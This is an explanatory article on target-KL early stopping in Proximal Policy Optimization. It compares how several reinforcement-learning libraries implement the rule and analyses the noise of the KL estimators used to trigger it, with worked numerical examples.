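# Target-KL early stopping in PPO: how it works and whether it prevents policy drift

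## How PPO updates a policy and why the size of the update matters

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the de facto standard among methods of its kind, with uses from robot locomotion to fine-tuning language models.

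PPO collects some experience, takes many small training steps on it, then discards it and collects more. Each step moves the policy a little further from the one that produced the experience. Target-KL early stopping ends the steps once the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, passes a set value. PPO then goes back to collecting data.

### The training loop

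In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state (such as a robot's joint angles and velocities), takes an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In PPO, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters.

The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and is often 0.99. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return.

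Improving a policy requires knowing which actions were good. Raw return is a poor guide because a mediocre action in an easy state can yield a higher return than an excellent action in a hard one, so PPO uses advantages instead. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening page of its Spinning Up course, defines an action's advantage as how much better it is to take that action in a given state than to pick one at random from the policy, assuming the agent follows the policy afterward. The advantages in a state average to zero under the policy. In practice, a second network, the critic, predicts the return from each state, and the code computes advantage estimates from those predictions and the rewards.

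One iteration of PPO then goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record the states, actions and rewards, together with the probability the policy gave to each action. This is the old policy, and it stays fixed for the rest of the iteration.
2. Estimate the advantage of every recorded action.
3. Shuffle the batch, split it into minibatches and take a gradient step on each. One sweep through the batch is a pass, and PPO makes several. The network that changes during these passes is the new policy.
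4. Discard the batch, let the new policy take the place of the old one, and start again.

PPO makes repeated passes over each batch, whereas the simplest policy-gradient methods take a single gradient step per batch. The extra passes get more learning out of data that may be hard to collect. But after the first gradient step, PPO is training a policy that differs from the one that collected the data. Montenegro and colleagues call this mismatch mild, since it lasts only until the next batch. Keeping the data for longer would make it worse. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) explains that old data no longer reflect the states the current policy visits, and that the resulting bias in the gradient compounds from update to update.

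### The surrogate objective and its flaw

To learn about the new policy from the old policy's actions, PPO reweights them. For each sampled action it computes the probability ratio

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

and the quantity it tries to increase, the surrogate objective, is the average of r × A over the batch, where A is the advantage. If the new policy takes an action 1.2 times as often as the old one did, that action's advantage counts 1.2 times. Raising the surrogate objective thus means making actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely.

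The reweighting corrects for the change in actions but not for the change in states. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced PPO's predecessor TRPO, starts from an exact identity in which the difference in return between two policies equals the new policy's expected advantage, summed over the states that the *new* policy visits. Samples of those states aren't available before the new policy is run, so the surrogate objective uses the old policy's states instead.

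A small invented task shows the consequence. Every episode begins in state A, where the agent either waits, which ends the episode, or goes on to state B, where it acts once more. The old policy goes on 1% of the time. Going on is worth one point more than waiting if the agent then follows the old policy in B. Suppose training pushes towards a new policy that goes on 90% of the time and that, in B, favours an inferior action, with an expected advantage of −2. This side effect can easily arise because one network serves both states and B rarely appears in the batch. Let t be the fraction of the way that the update has moved the action probabilities from the old policy towards the new one.

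In state A the new policy's expected advantage is 0.89t, and in state B it is −2t. Per episode, the surrogate objective weights B by the old policy's 1% chance of visiting it, giving 0.87t. The true change in return weights B by the new policy's chance of visiting it, 0.01 + 0.89t, giving 0.87t − 1.78t². The two are nearly equal for small t. The true return peaks near t = 0.25 and returns to its starting value just before t = 0.5. At t = 1 it has fallen by 0.91, while the surrogate objective has risen by 0.87.

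Schulman and colleagues show that the surrogate and the true return have the same value and gradient at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. However, the gradient does not determine how small the step must be.

Keeping the network's parameters from moving much is not enough either. According to OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, another Spinning Up page, seemingly small differences in parameters can make very large differences in performance, so a single bad step can collapse a policy's performance. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues directly tested what happens when nothing limits the update. They trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Making several passes on the surrogate objective without any limit gave an average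 score of −0.39. The average was negative because of one task, a running robot called half-cheetah, on which training left the policy far worse than random. With PPO's clipping, explained below, the average was 0.82.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Since parameters are a bad yardstick, researchers compare the action probabilities themselves. Two measures matter here. For distributions p and q over the same actions,

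TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event, so it lies between 0 and 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(a)/q(a)) over actions a drawn from p. It is zero when the distributions are equal and has no upper limit. Swapping p and q can change its value, so it is not strictly a distance. When p is the old policy and q is the new one, the average is over actions that the old policy took, which are the actions in the batch.

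If the old policy gives each of two actions in a state probability 0.5 and the new policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The KL divergence from old to new is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. In the other direction it is 0.0201, so the order hardly matters for a change of this size. If the new policy instead gives the actions 0.9 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.4, and the KL divergence is 0.51 from old to new and 0.37 from new to old. Schulman and colleagues report a KL divergence of about 0.02 after PPO's first update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Measured by KL divergence, that update moved the policy on average about as far as a change from 50:50 to 60:40.

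Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV² ≤ KL / 2

In the example, the two sides are nearly equal, at 0.0100 on the left and 0.0102 on the right. If the new policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the sides are 0.16 and 0.26. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, but the reverse is not true. If the new policy gives probability zero to an action that the old policy takes once in a thousand times, the total variation may be 0.001 while the KL divergence is infinite.

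### The improvement bound

Total variation earns its place because it limits how wrong the surrogate objective can be. Write J for the expected return, L for the surrogate objective, α for the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, and ξ for the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Schulman and colleagues proved that

J(new) ≥ J(old) + L/(1−γ) − [4ξγ/(1−γ)²] × α²

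In their notation, the surrogate is the sum of the first two terms on the right, so the true return is at least the surrogate minus a penalty. PPO drops J(old) and the factor 1/(1−γ), which doesn't change which policy is best.

One of their two proofs shows where each factor in the penalty comes from. If the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most α in every state, the two can be run side by side on shared random numbers so that, at each step, they choose the same action with probability at least 1−α. After t steps, the probability that they have ever chosen different actions is at most tα, and they can be in different states only if they have. In any one state, the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2αξ in size, because the old policy's is zero and at most α of the probability has moved to other actions. Using the old policy's states instead of the new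 policy's at step t therefore introduces an error of at most 2 × tα × 2αξ. Summing this over all steps, with the discount γᵗ, gives the penalty.

So α appears squared because two things must happen together: the new policy must reach different states and behave differently once there. The t² term in the two-state task arose in the same way. Halving the size of the update quarters the penalty but only roughly halves the gain in the surrogate objective, so small enough steps are safe. The factor ξ reflects how much the choice of action matters, since a mistaken choice does little harm where all actions are about equally good. The γ in the numerator makes the penalty vanish when γ is 0, because an agent that optimizes only the immediate reward loses nothing by ending up in a different state. The factor 1/(1−γ)² is the square of the effective horizon, the number of steps over which rewards still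 count for much. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the factor is 10,000.

By Pinsker's inequality, the bound still holds if we replace α² with half the largest KL divergence in any state. Current work still builds on this bound; for example, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to unify reinforcement-learning methods for language models.

A maximum over all states cannot be measured from a batch. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proved a related bound that replaces the squared maximum with the *average* total variation over states the old policy visits. That average is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence, so their result gives some theoretical support to a quantity that training code can estimate. The bound still involves a maximum over states, because its coefficient contains the largest expected advantage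 of the new policy in any state.

Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) explain in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* that the lower bound on improvement weakens as repeated passes over the same batch move the new policy away from the one that collected it. After enough passes, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. This suggests looking for the right moment to stop reusing the batch.

### Trust regions and clipping

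A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one that the surrogate objective remains a reliable guide to the true return. A precise definition needs a measure of distance between policies and a maximum distance. Achiam and colleagues use the term for the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most some δ. TRPO uses a fairly elaborate calculation to look for the policy with the highest surrogate objective in such a set.

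The user chooses δ, the radius of TRPO's trust region, rather than deriving it from the theorem. Schulman and colleagues observed that the penalty in their bound would make the steps very small if used as derived, so they replaced it with a constraint. They then constrained the average KL divergence instead of the maximum as a heuristic, because a separate constraint for every state was impractical. TRPO's trust region is therefore looser than the one its guarantee describes.

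PPO does without a constraint and alters the objective instead. For each sample it uses

min( r × A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the interval from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearer end of it, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. The formula comes down to two cases:

- If the advantage is positive, the term equals min(r, 1+ε) × A. It grows as the action becomes more likely, up to a ratio of 1+ε, and is flat beyond that.
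- If the advantage is negative, the term equals max(r, 1−ε) × A. It grows as the action becomes less likely, down to a ratio of 1−ε, and is flat beyond that.

Where the term is flat, its gradient is zero, so that sample stops pushing the policy further in the favoured direction. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, for example because a good action has become much less likely, the gradient remains nonzero and pushes the policy back. In the two-action example, moving from 50:50 to 60:40 gives ratios of 1.2 and 0.8. If ε = 0.2 and the first action is better, samples of both actions have just reached their limits.

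Clipping removes a sample's incentive to move the policy further, but it does not prevent the move, because gradient steps on other samples change the same network. For this reason, *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) states that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region. OpenAI's Spinning Up page on the algorithm, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, also says that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. The Spinning Up code addresses this by stopping gradient steps once the mean KL divergence between the two policies exceeds a threshold.

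Target-KL early stopping monitors essentially the same KL divergence that TRPO constrains, and its threshold resembles TRPO's δ. However, TRPO chooses its new policy from within the trust region, while early stopping halts the gradient steps only after the measured KL has exceeded the threshold. This difference raises the question of whether early stopping limits policy updates as a trust region does.

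## The stopping rule, step by step

Target-KL early stopping adds one test to PPO's training loop. The version below follows *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, the PPO file in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement-learning library.

```
repeat until training ends:
    collect a batch with the current policy (the "old policy")
    estimate the advantages
    for pass = 1 to 10:
        shuffle the batch and split it into minibatches
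        for each minibatch:
            compute the loss
            kl = estimated KL from old to new policy, on this minibatch
            if kl > 1.5 × target:
                leave both inner loops
            take one gradient step
    discard the batch
```

Estimating the KL adds almost no computation, because PPO already calculates every sample's probability ratio for its loss and the code reuses those ratios.

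### One iteration in Stable-Baselines3

By default, Stable-Baselines3 collects 2,048 steps from one environment and splits them into minibatches of 64. Each pass over the data therefore takes 32 gradient steps, and the 10 passes in an iteration take at most 320. The default target is `None`, which turns the test off, so all 320 gradient steps run. The library still computes and logs the KL estimate, so a user can watch it before choosing a target.

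Suppose the user sets the target to 0.01, which makes the threshold 0.015. An iteration might go like this (the KL values are invented).

1. On the first minibatch, the new policy is still identical to the old one. Every ratio is 1 and the KL estimate is 0, so the first gradient step always goes ahead.
2. From the second minibatch on, the estimate is above zero. It reaches 0.004 on the last minibatch of the first pass, 0.008 at the end of the second and 0.013 at the end of the third.
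3. On the twelfth minibatch of the fourth pass, the estimate is 0.0162. This is above 0.015, so the code leaves both loops without taking a step on that minibatch.

By then the policy has taken 3 × 32 + 11 = 107 gradient steps. The code skips the remaining 213 and keeps the policy from step 107. The overshoot, the amount by which the KL exceeds the threshold when the updates stop, is 0.0012 on that minibatch.

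Because the test can stop the update in the middle of a pass, some samples are used more often than others. Here, 704 of them have contributed to four gradient steps and the other 1,344 to three. A stop in the first pass wastes more data. If the twelfth minibatch of that pass had triggered it, about two thirds of the batch would have been discarded without being used to train the policy.

The logged KL value can fail to show an early stop. Stable-Baselines3 clears its list of KL estimates at the start of each pass and logs the list's average at the end of the iteration. In the example, the estimates in the fourth pass climb from about 0.013 to 0.0162, so the logged average would probably be below the threshold even though the test had triggered a stop. The `n_updates` counter is more reliable for detecting stops. It goes up by one for each pass begun, so it would rise by 4 in this iteration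 instead of the usual 10.

### How other libraries apply the test

Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library, turns the rule on by default with a target of 0.01. OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo* uses no minibatches, so every gradient step uses all 4,000 environment steps collected in that iteration. Before each of up to 80 policy updates, the code estimates the KL on the whole batch, averaging across any parallel processes, and skips the remaining updates if the result is above 1.5 times the target. Each estimate therefore uses 4,000 samples, compared with 64 in Stable-Baselines3.

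Spinning Up also has a TensorFlow version with the same settings and the same factor of 1.5, but it tests the KL estimate after the gradient step instead of before it. In OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.tf1.ppo.ppo*, a single call both takes the step and returns the estimate. The gradient depends on the same action probabilities as the estimate, so the estimate describes the policy before the step. All else being equal, the TensorFlow version therefore stops one gradient step later than the PyTorch version.

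CleanRL, a library that puts each algorithm in a single file, tests less often. At the end of each pass, its PPO scripts compare the KL estimate from the last minibatch with the target, without the factor of 1.5. As in Stable-Baselines3, the rule is off by default. According to CleanRL's documentation page, *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)*, the scripts follow the choices in the ICLR Blog Track post *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*. That post's example setting is also 0.01.

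| Version | Data behind each estimate | When the test happens | Stops above | Default target | Critic after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 | current minibatch (64 samples) | before every gradient step | 1.5 × target | none | stops too |
| OpenAI, Spinning Up in PyTorch | whole batch (4,000 samples) | before every policy step | 1.5 × target | 0.01 | takes all 80 of its steps |
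| OpenAI, Spinning Up in TensorFlow | whole batch (4,000 samples) | after every policy step, on the estimate from before it | 1.5 × target | 0.01 | takes all 80 of its steps |
| CleanRL | last minibatch of the pass | after every pass | target | none | stops too |

The same target can therefore stop training at different points. In the example above, CleanRL's rule with a target of 0.01 would stop training at the end of the third pass, after 96 steps, because 0.013 is above 0.01. If CleanRL multiplied the target by 1.5, the limit would be 0.015, and training would continue at least to the end of the fourth pass, at 128 steps. Stable-Baselines3 stopped at 107 steps.

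When the test runs once per pass, PPO uses every sample at least once and all samples equally often, but the first pass always runs to completion, however far it moves the policy.

### The factor of 1.5

Neither Stable-Baselines3 nor Spinning Up gives a reason for the 1.5 in its code. The number may come from the PPO paper, which describes a variant that penalizes the KL divergence, in addition to the clipping method. This variant doubles the penalty whenever the KL exceeds 1.5 times its target. The paper describes the 1.5 as a heuristic choice.

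The factor fits the description in OpenAI's Spinning Up documentation, which defines the target as "roughly what KL divergence we think is appropriate" after an update and gives 0.01 and 0.05 as typical values. On that reading, the target is a typical size for an update, so the threshold has to be somewhat higher, or ordinary variation would constantly trigger the stop. The rule does not pull the KL towards the target, so if 80 steps move the policy by only 0.004, the update ends at 0.004.

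Multiplying the KL threshold by 1.5 also lets the policy move only about 22% further, because for small changes the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved (the square root of 1.5 is about 1.22). If the old policy gives each of two actions a probability of 0.5, a KL of 0.01 corresponds to a shift to about 57:43, and a KL of 0.015 to about 59:41. The factor matters mainly to people who copy a target from one library to another or compare published results by their targets.

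"The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization", an ICLR Blog Track post, reports that the KL estimate generally stayed below 0.02 in runs that had no early stopping by default, and it describes much higher values as a sign of a bug. A threshold of 0.015 is close enough to that range that it could occasionally trigger in a healthy run.

### What happens to the critic

The KL divergence measures change only in the policy, but PPO also trains the critic on the same batch. Whether early stopping also ends the critic's updates on that batch depends on how the code combines the two losses.

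Stable-Baselines3 adds them up:

loss = policy loss + 0.5 × value loss + entropy term

The value loss is the critic's squared prediction error. The entropy term rewards randomness in the policy, and its default weight is zero. One optimizer takes one step on the sum. The test comes before that step, so leaving the loop stops training for both the policy and the critic. In the example, the critic gets 107 gradient steps on the batch instead of 320. CleanRL's rule has the same effect, as the ICLR Blog Track post points out.

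Spinning Up gives the critic its own optimizer and its own loop, which runs after the policy's loop ends. The critic takes 80 steps on the full batch, even if the policy stopped after 5.

The difference could matter because the next iteration's advantage estimates depend on the critic's predictions. A Stable-Baselines3 user who sets a low target to slow the policy also slows the critic, perhaps without realising it. If performance then drops, the cause could be the smaller policy updates or the worse advantage estimates, and the learning curve alone won't distinguish them. There is some indirect evidence for training the critic separately. The post mentions that optimizing the value function separately turned out to be important in Phasic Policy Gradient, a later relative of PPO, though that result isn't about early stopping.

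The policy and critic can't always be trained in separate loops. In CleanRL's Atari implementation, they share the layers that process the screen image, so training the critic further would change the policy even after the KL test had stopped the policy's own updates. Stopping both is the simplest way to prevent this when the network is shared. If the networks are separate, the critic can keep training because its updates don't affect the KL divergence.

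### Keeping the last policy or going back

Everything so far keeps whatever policy exists when the test fires, and that policy is by construction already past the threshold, at least on the data used for the test. An obvious alternative is to go back to an earlier one. Dossa (2023), in *Human Cognition-Inspired High-Level Decision-Making for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on early stopping in PPO, gave the two options names:

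- **KLE-Stop** (for "KL Enforcement-Stop") ends the updates and keeps the current policy.
- **KLE-Rollback** ends the updates and restores the policy from before the update that crossed the threshold.

In Dossa's pseudocode, as in CleanRL, the test runs after each complete pass, using the KL from the last minibatch and no factor of 1.5. KLE-Rollback therefore undoes a whole pass rather than a single gradient step. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.01, the third pass ends at a KL of 0.013. KLE-Stop keeps that policy, which has had 96 gradient steps. KLE-Rollback returns to the policy from the end of the second pass, where the KL was 0.008, and discards 32 steps. It also needs a copy of the network from the end of the previous pass, which takes little memory for the small networks used in control tasks.

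Dossa studied the second variant because KLE-Stop produces policies just outside the region the user intended. They may end up much further outside, since a single large step can take the KL well past the threshold.

If the first pass crosses the threshold, KLE-Rollback restores the old policy, so the iteration changes nothing. The agent then collects a fresh batch with the same policy and tries again. Losing an occasional iteration this way does little harm. But if the learning rate is so high that the first pass nearly always crosses the threshold, training would almost stall, whereas KLE-Stop would keep making larger updates than intended.

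### Where the practice came from

The ICLR Blog Track post traces early stopping to Spinning Up and to modular_rl, a code repository by PPO's first author, John Schulman. The repository that accompanied the PPO paper, openai/baselines, never included early stopping and uses a fixed number of passes.

A published description appeared in July 2017, the same month as the PPO paper. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained simulated bodies at DeepMind to run, jump and climb over obstacle courses. They used a version of PPO that spreads the work over many machines and limits the policy's movement with a KL penalty instead of clipping. The algorithm in the main text has no early stopping. The detailed listing in the appendix, which gives the procedure for each worker machine, applies the KL divergence in several places:

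- The objective always includes a penalty proportional to the KL, with an adjustable coefficient.
- Once the KL exceeds 2 times the target, a second penalty applies, which grows with the square of the excess.
- Once the KL exceeds 4 times the target, the worker breaks off and goes on to the next iteration.

Heess and colleagues already broke off updates at a multiple of a KL target, and they call this "early stopping". Their threshold is 4 times the target, which by the square-root rule is about twice the intended distance, so the stop serves as a backup to two penalties. In Spinning Up and Stable-Baselines3, the stop is the only part of the algorithm that responds to the KL.

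Read literally, the listing's jump to the next iteration skips both the critic's updates and the final lines that raise the penalty coefficient when the KL has been too high. The penalty would therefore stay unchanged in the iterations where the policy moved most excessively. The actual program may well have behaved differently, as pseudocode is often loose about such details. Heess and colleagues say in a single sentence that early stopping further improves stability, but they give no comparison to support this.

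The rule took its present form in OpenAI's Spinning Up, released in 2018: clipping in the objective, no KL penalty, and a stop at 1.5 times the target KL. The course's reading list includes the paper by Heess and colleagues, though the documentation presents early stopping only as one of the tricks found in PPO implementations.

Stable-Baselines3 borrows some of its code from Spinning Up. In the description of the `target_kl` setting, its developers explain that "the clipping is not enough to prevent large update" and cite issue 213 from the predecessor library, Stable Baselines, but they left the setting off by default.

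Dossa came across the rule while trying to reproduce PPO's results, and after surveying related work reported finding no discussion of it in the literature. The appendix by Heess and colleagues had discussed the rule earlier, but very briefly. It is still fair to say the rule spread through code rather than papers. As a result, "PPO" in a published experiment may or may not include the rule, depending on the library and its default settings.

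### A maximum instead of a fixed number

The user sets a maximum number of gradient steps for each batch, and the rule can end the updates sooner, so the actual number can vary from one iteration to the next. Without the rule, every batch gets the number of steps the user set. Dossa describes the rule as a way of choosing the number of passes during training.

There is little agreement on what the fixed number of passes should be. Dossa notes that Schulman and colleagues used 10 passes for one set of simulated robotics tasks and 15 for another, and calls Spinning Up's 80 surprising. But each of Spinning Up's passes is a single step on the whole batch, so 80 passes come to only a quarter of the 320 steps that Stable-Baselines3 takes in 10 passes. The 80 also makes sense as a maximum that the user doesn't expect to reach often. The higher the maximum, the more the KL threshold determines how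 much training each batch gets.

The rule doesn't affect the size or direction of a step, which depend on the learning rate, the optimizer and the objective. If the steps in an iteration all push in roughly the same direction, halving the learning rate about doubles the number of steps before the test fires, and the policy ends up in a similar place. Many implementations also reduce the learning rate towards zero during training, so a rule that cuts most iterations short at the start may rarely fire near the end.

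Extreme settings make the differences between the versions plain. With a very high target, the test never fires and all of them reduce to ordinary PPO. With a target close to zero, they come apart:

- Spinning Up's PyTorch version takes one policy step per batch, using all of the data. This is essentially the simplest policy-gradient method, the one PPO was meant to improve on.
- Spinning Up's TensorFlow version takes two, because it only tests after stepping.
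- Stable-Baselines3 also takes one step, but on a single minibatch of 64 samples, and discards the other 97% of the batch.
- CleanRL and KLE-Stop complete one full pass.
- KLE-Rollback never changes the policy at all.

In practice, a target that is too low mostly wastes data. Each iteration still collects its full batch, and stopping early saves only the computing time of the cancelled gradient steps, a saving Dossa calls marginal. The waste is tolerable with a simulator that produces data quickly. Cutting most updates short would matter more on a physical robot, because collecting each batch takes time and wears the hardware.

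## How the KL divergence is estimated during training

Every version of the rule compares its threshold with an estimate of the KL divergence. The exact divergence in a state is a sum over all the actions the agent could have taken there, but the batch records only the action it took, so PPO code estimates the divergence from the recorded actions.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, gives three reasons to estimate the KL instead of calculating it exactly: the exact calculation may need too much computation or memory, it may have no formula, or the programmer may want simpler code that stores one log-probability per sample. He considers the third reason reasonable when the KL is only a diagnostic. According to *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, exact calculation is intractable for language models. On most control tasks, the reason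 for estimating is simplicity. The exact KL is a short sum when there are few discrete actions, and it has a simple formula for the Gaussian policies common in robotics. But both calculations need the old policy's whole distribution in every state, and the buffer in OpenAI's Spinning Up code keeps only the log-probability of the action taken. Early stopping uses the KL as more than a diagnostic, so errors in the estimate can change when training on a batch ends.

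### Two estimators, k1 and k3

The two estimators in common use, with the names Schulman gave them, are both functions of the probability ratio r:

k1 = −log r

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The code computes one of them for each sample and averages.

k1 comes straight from the definition of KL(old‖new), which is the average of −log r over the old policy's actions, so it is correct in expectation, or unbiased. However, k1 is negative whenever the new policy has made the sampled action more likely, which is the case for about half the samples. The small KL divergence is what remains after large positive and negative terms cancel.

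k3 adds r − 1 to this. Over the old policy's actions, the average of r is

Σ old(a) × new(a)/old(a) = Σ new(a) = 1

so r − 1 averages to zero, and k3 is unbiased too. The addition removes most of the noise. When r is close to 1, −log r is approximately −(r − 1) + ½(r − 1)². The first term swings between positive and negative and averages to nothing, while the second carries the information about distance. Adding r − 1 cancels the first and leaves the second. Because log r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is never negative, even for a single sample.

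Schulman had used a third estimator, k2 = ½(log r)², in his code. Its variance is about as low as k3's, but it is biased. In his test with two Gaussians, the bias was 0.2% of the true value at a KL of 0.005 and 25% at a KL of 0.5.

The proofs that k1 and k3 are unbiased assume that the new policy doesn't depend on the samples. PPO trains the new policy on those samples, so the two estimators are only approximately unbiased.

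### False stops and missed stops

Take the earlier example of a move from 50:50 to 60:40, where the true KL is 0.0204. A single sample gives one of two values:

| Sampled action | r | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.2 | −0.182 | 0.0177 |
| second | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.0231 |
| average | 1 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 |
| standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.203 | 0.0027 |

The standard error, the typical error of an average over n samples, is the standard deviation of one sample divided by √n. With the 64 samples of a Stable-Baselines3 minibatch, the standard error of k1 is 0.025, which is larger than the KL divergence itself. With Spinning Up's 4,000 samples, it is 0.003. k1 would need about 350,000 samples to match the standard error of k3 with 64 samples.

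The threshold is again 0.015. The 60:40 policy has a KL above this and should trigger a stop. A policy that has moved only to 55:45 has a KL of 0.005, a third of the threshold, and should not. The chances that a single test triggers a stop are as follows.

| New policy | True KL | k1, 64 samples | k1, 4,000 samples | k3, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 0.0050 | 19% | almost 0% | 0% |
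| 60:40 | 0.0204 | 55% | 95% | 100% |

On a small minibatch, the k1 estimate falls below the threshold 45% of the time when the true KL divergence is above it, and k1 stops a harmless update 19% of the time. For the 60:40 policy, the k1 estimate is negative in 19% of minibatches, although the true KL divergence can't be negative. In this example, k3 always leads to the correct decision because both of its possible values are on the correct side of the threshold for each policy.

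The two-action example makes k3 look better than it is, because both ratios are equally far from 1. Schulman's Gaussian test is closer to a robot's policy. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. Averaging 64 samples reduces these figures to 2.5 and 0.18 times.

For small updates, the standard deviation of k1 is about √(2 × KL), regardless of the action space. Averaging k1 over about 2/KL samples therefore gives a standard error equal to the KL itself. For a KL of 0.01, that is 200 samples. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the KL takes 100 times as many, or 20,000. For a given number of samples, the relative error is larger when the KL is smaller, and early stopping depends on measuring small KL values.

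Even with k3, the estimate can be wrong because the policy may have changed a lot in some states and hardly at all in others. The stopping rule is meant to track the average KL over the states in the batch, and a minibatch with an unusual mix of states gives a misleading average even if the code calculates the KL in each state exactly.

### Why Stable-Baselines3 changed its estimator

Stable-Baselines3 used k1 until 2021. In May of that year, a user asked the developers to replace it with k3, citing Schulman's post. Lightrun's *Better KL Divergence Approximation* reproduces the request. The user pointed out that k1 can be negative, although a KL divergence cannot, and that large negative values could distort the comparison with the threshold. The user described the replacement as basically a one-line change.

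The developers adopted k3 in release 1.1.0 that July. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2022), the same release also moved the test from the end of each pass to before each gradient step. The old test averaged the estimates from all the minibatches in a pass, or 2,048 samples with the default settings. For the 60:40 policy, this gives k1 a standard error of about 0.0045. The new test uses one minibatch of 64 samples, on which k1 would be hardly better than chance for that policy, so testing at every step is practical only with a less noisy estimator.

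The release also added a function that calculates the KL divergence between two distributions, but PPO's early-stopping test still estimates the divergence from the sampled actions.

Other libraries still use k1. Spinning Up can do so because it averages over the whole batch. DI-engine, another reinforcement-learning library, also computes k1 in its PPO loss function.

### Many noisy checks

Stable-Baselines3 can check the estimated KL divergence against the threshold 320 times in one iteration, and it ends the updates as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. If it misses a stop because an estimate was too low, it can still stop one gradient step later, but after a mistaken stop the updates don't resume until the next batch. Repeated testing therefore makes the rule stop too early more often than too late.

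Suppose the estimator is k1, the minibatch size is 64, and the policy stays at 55:45. Each test then has a 19% chance of triggering a stop. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through ten tests without a stop is 12%, and the chance of completing a pass of 32 is about 0.1%. Most iterations would end within a few steps, with the policy still far below the threshold. If the policy were at 60:40 instead, the chance of five tests in a row failing to trigger a stop would be only 2%.

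k3 reduces this problem without eliminating it. For a Gaussian policy whose mean has shifted slightly, by the same amount in every state, the chance that a minibatch of 64 gives an estimate above 0.015 is roughly 0.6% at a true KL of 0.010 and 9% at 0.012. A policy that stayed at 0.010 for a whole pass would have about a one-in-six chance of being stopped. At 0.012, the odds of a stop pass one half within eight tests. If the KL rises slowly, a threshold of 0.015 therefore behaves more like one of 0.012. Differences between states add further noise and push the effective threshold lower still.

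With smaller minibatches, each KL estimate is noisier and each pass over the data includes more tests, so noise is more likely to trigger a stop. Halving the minibatch size without changing the target therefore makes the stopping rule stricter.

Spinning Up also tests repeatedly, up to 80 times, but always on the same 4,000 samples. The estimate's error changes little from one test to the next, so the tests don't amount to 80 separate chances of a false alarm. But if the batch happens to give too low an estimate, further tests on it won't correct the error.

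### When k3 does badly

k3 depends on r − 1 averaging to zero. That can fail badly in a finite sample when a few actions have very large ratios.

Suppose the old policy takes a certain action once in 10,000 times and the new policy takes it 2% of the time, so its probability ratio is 200. Every other action becomes slightly less likely, with a ratio of 0.98. The true KL is 0.0196, so a rule with a threshold of 0.015 should stop the updates. But 99.4% of minibatches of 64 don't contain the rare action. In those minibatches, k3 gives 0.0002, about a hundredth of the true value, while k1 gives 0.0201, which is close to it. When the rare action does appear, its k3 value is about 194, which raises the minibatch average to about 3. k3 is still unbiased because these rare, large overestimates offset the many underestimates.

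Gaussian policies have a similar weakness if an update makes them more random. When the new standard deviation is at least √2 times the old one, k3 has infinite variance. At a ratio of √2, each widened action dimension adds about 0.097 to the KL, which is several times the usual threshold. Prompt early stopping would therefore seldom let the policy get this far, but a single large gradient step could still take it there.

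Logging both estimators adds almost no computation, since they use the same ratio. On a large batch they should roughly agree. If k1 stays well above k3, the new policy may have moved probability to actions that are missing from the batch.

### Which direction the estimate measures

Stable-Baselines3 estimates KL(old‖new), the same direction that TRPO constrains, because it averages (r − 1) − log r over samples from the old policy. Descriptions of the rule don't always agree on this direction. A code comment in Stable-Baselines3 describes the estimate as an approximate form of "reverse KL Divergence", which by a common convention would mean KL(new‖old), with the distribution being trained first.

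Dossa's thesis writes the divergence for early stopping as KL(new‖old), but it writes TRPO's constraint with the old policy first. If the experiments used one of the usual sampled estimates, they measured KL(old‖new) regardless of the formula. Estimating KL(new‖old) from the same data requires a different estimator, which Schulman also derives: r log r − (r − 1), where r is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's.

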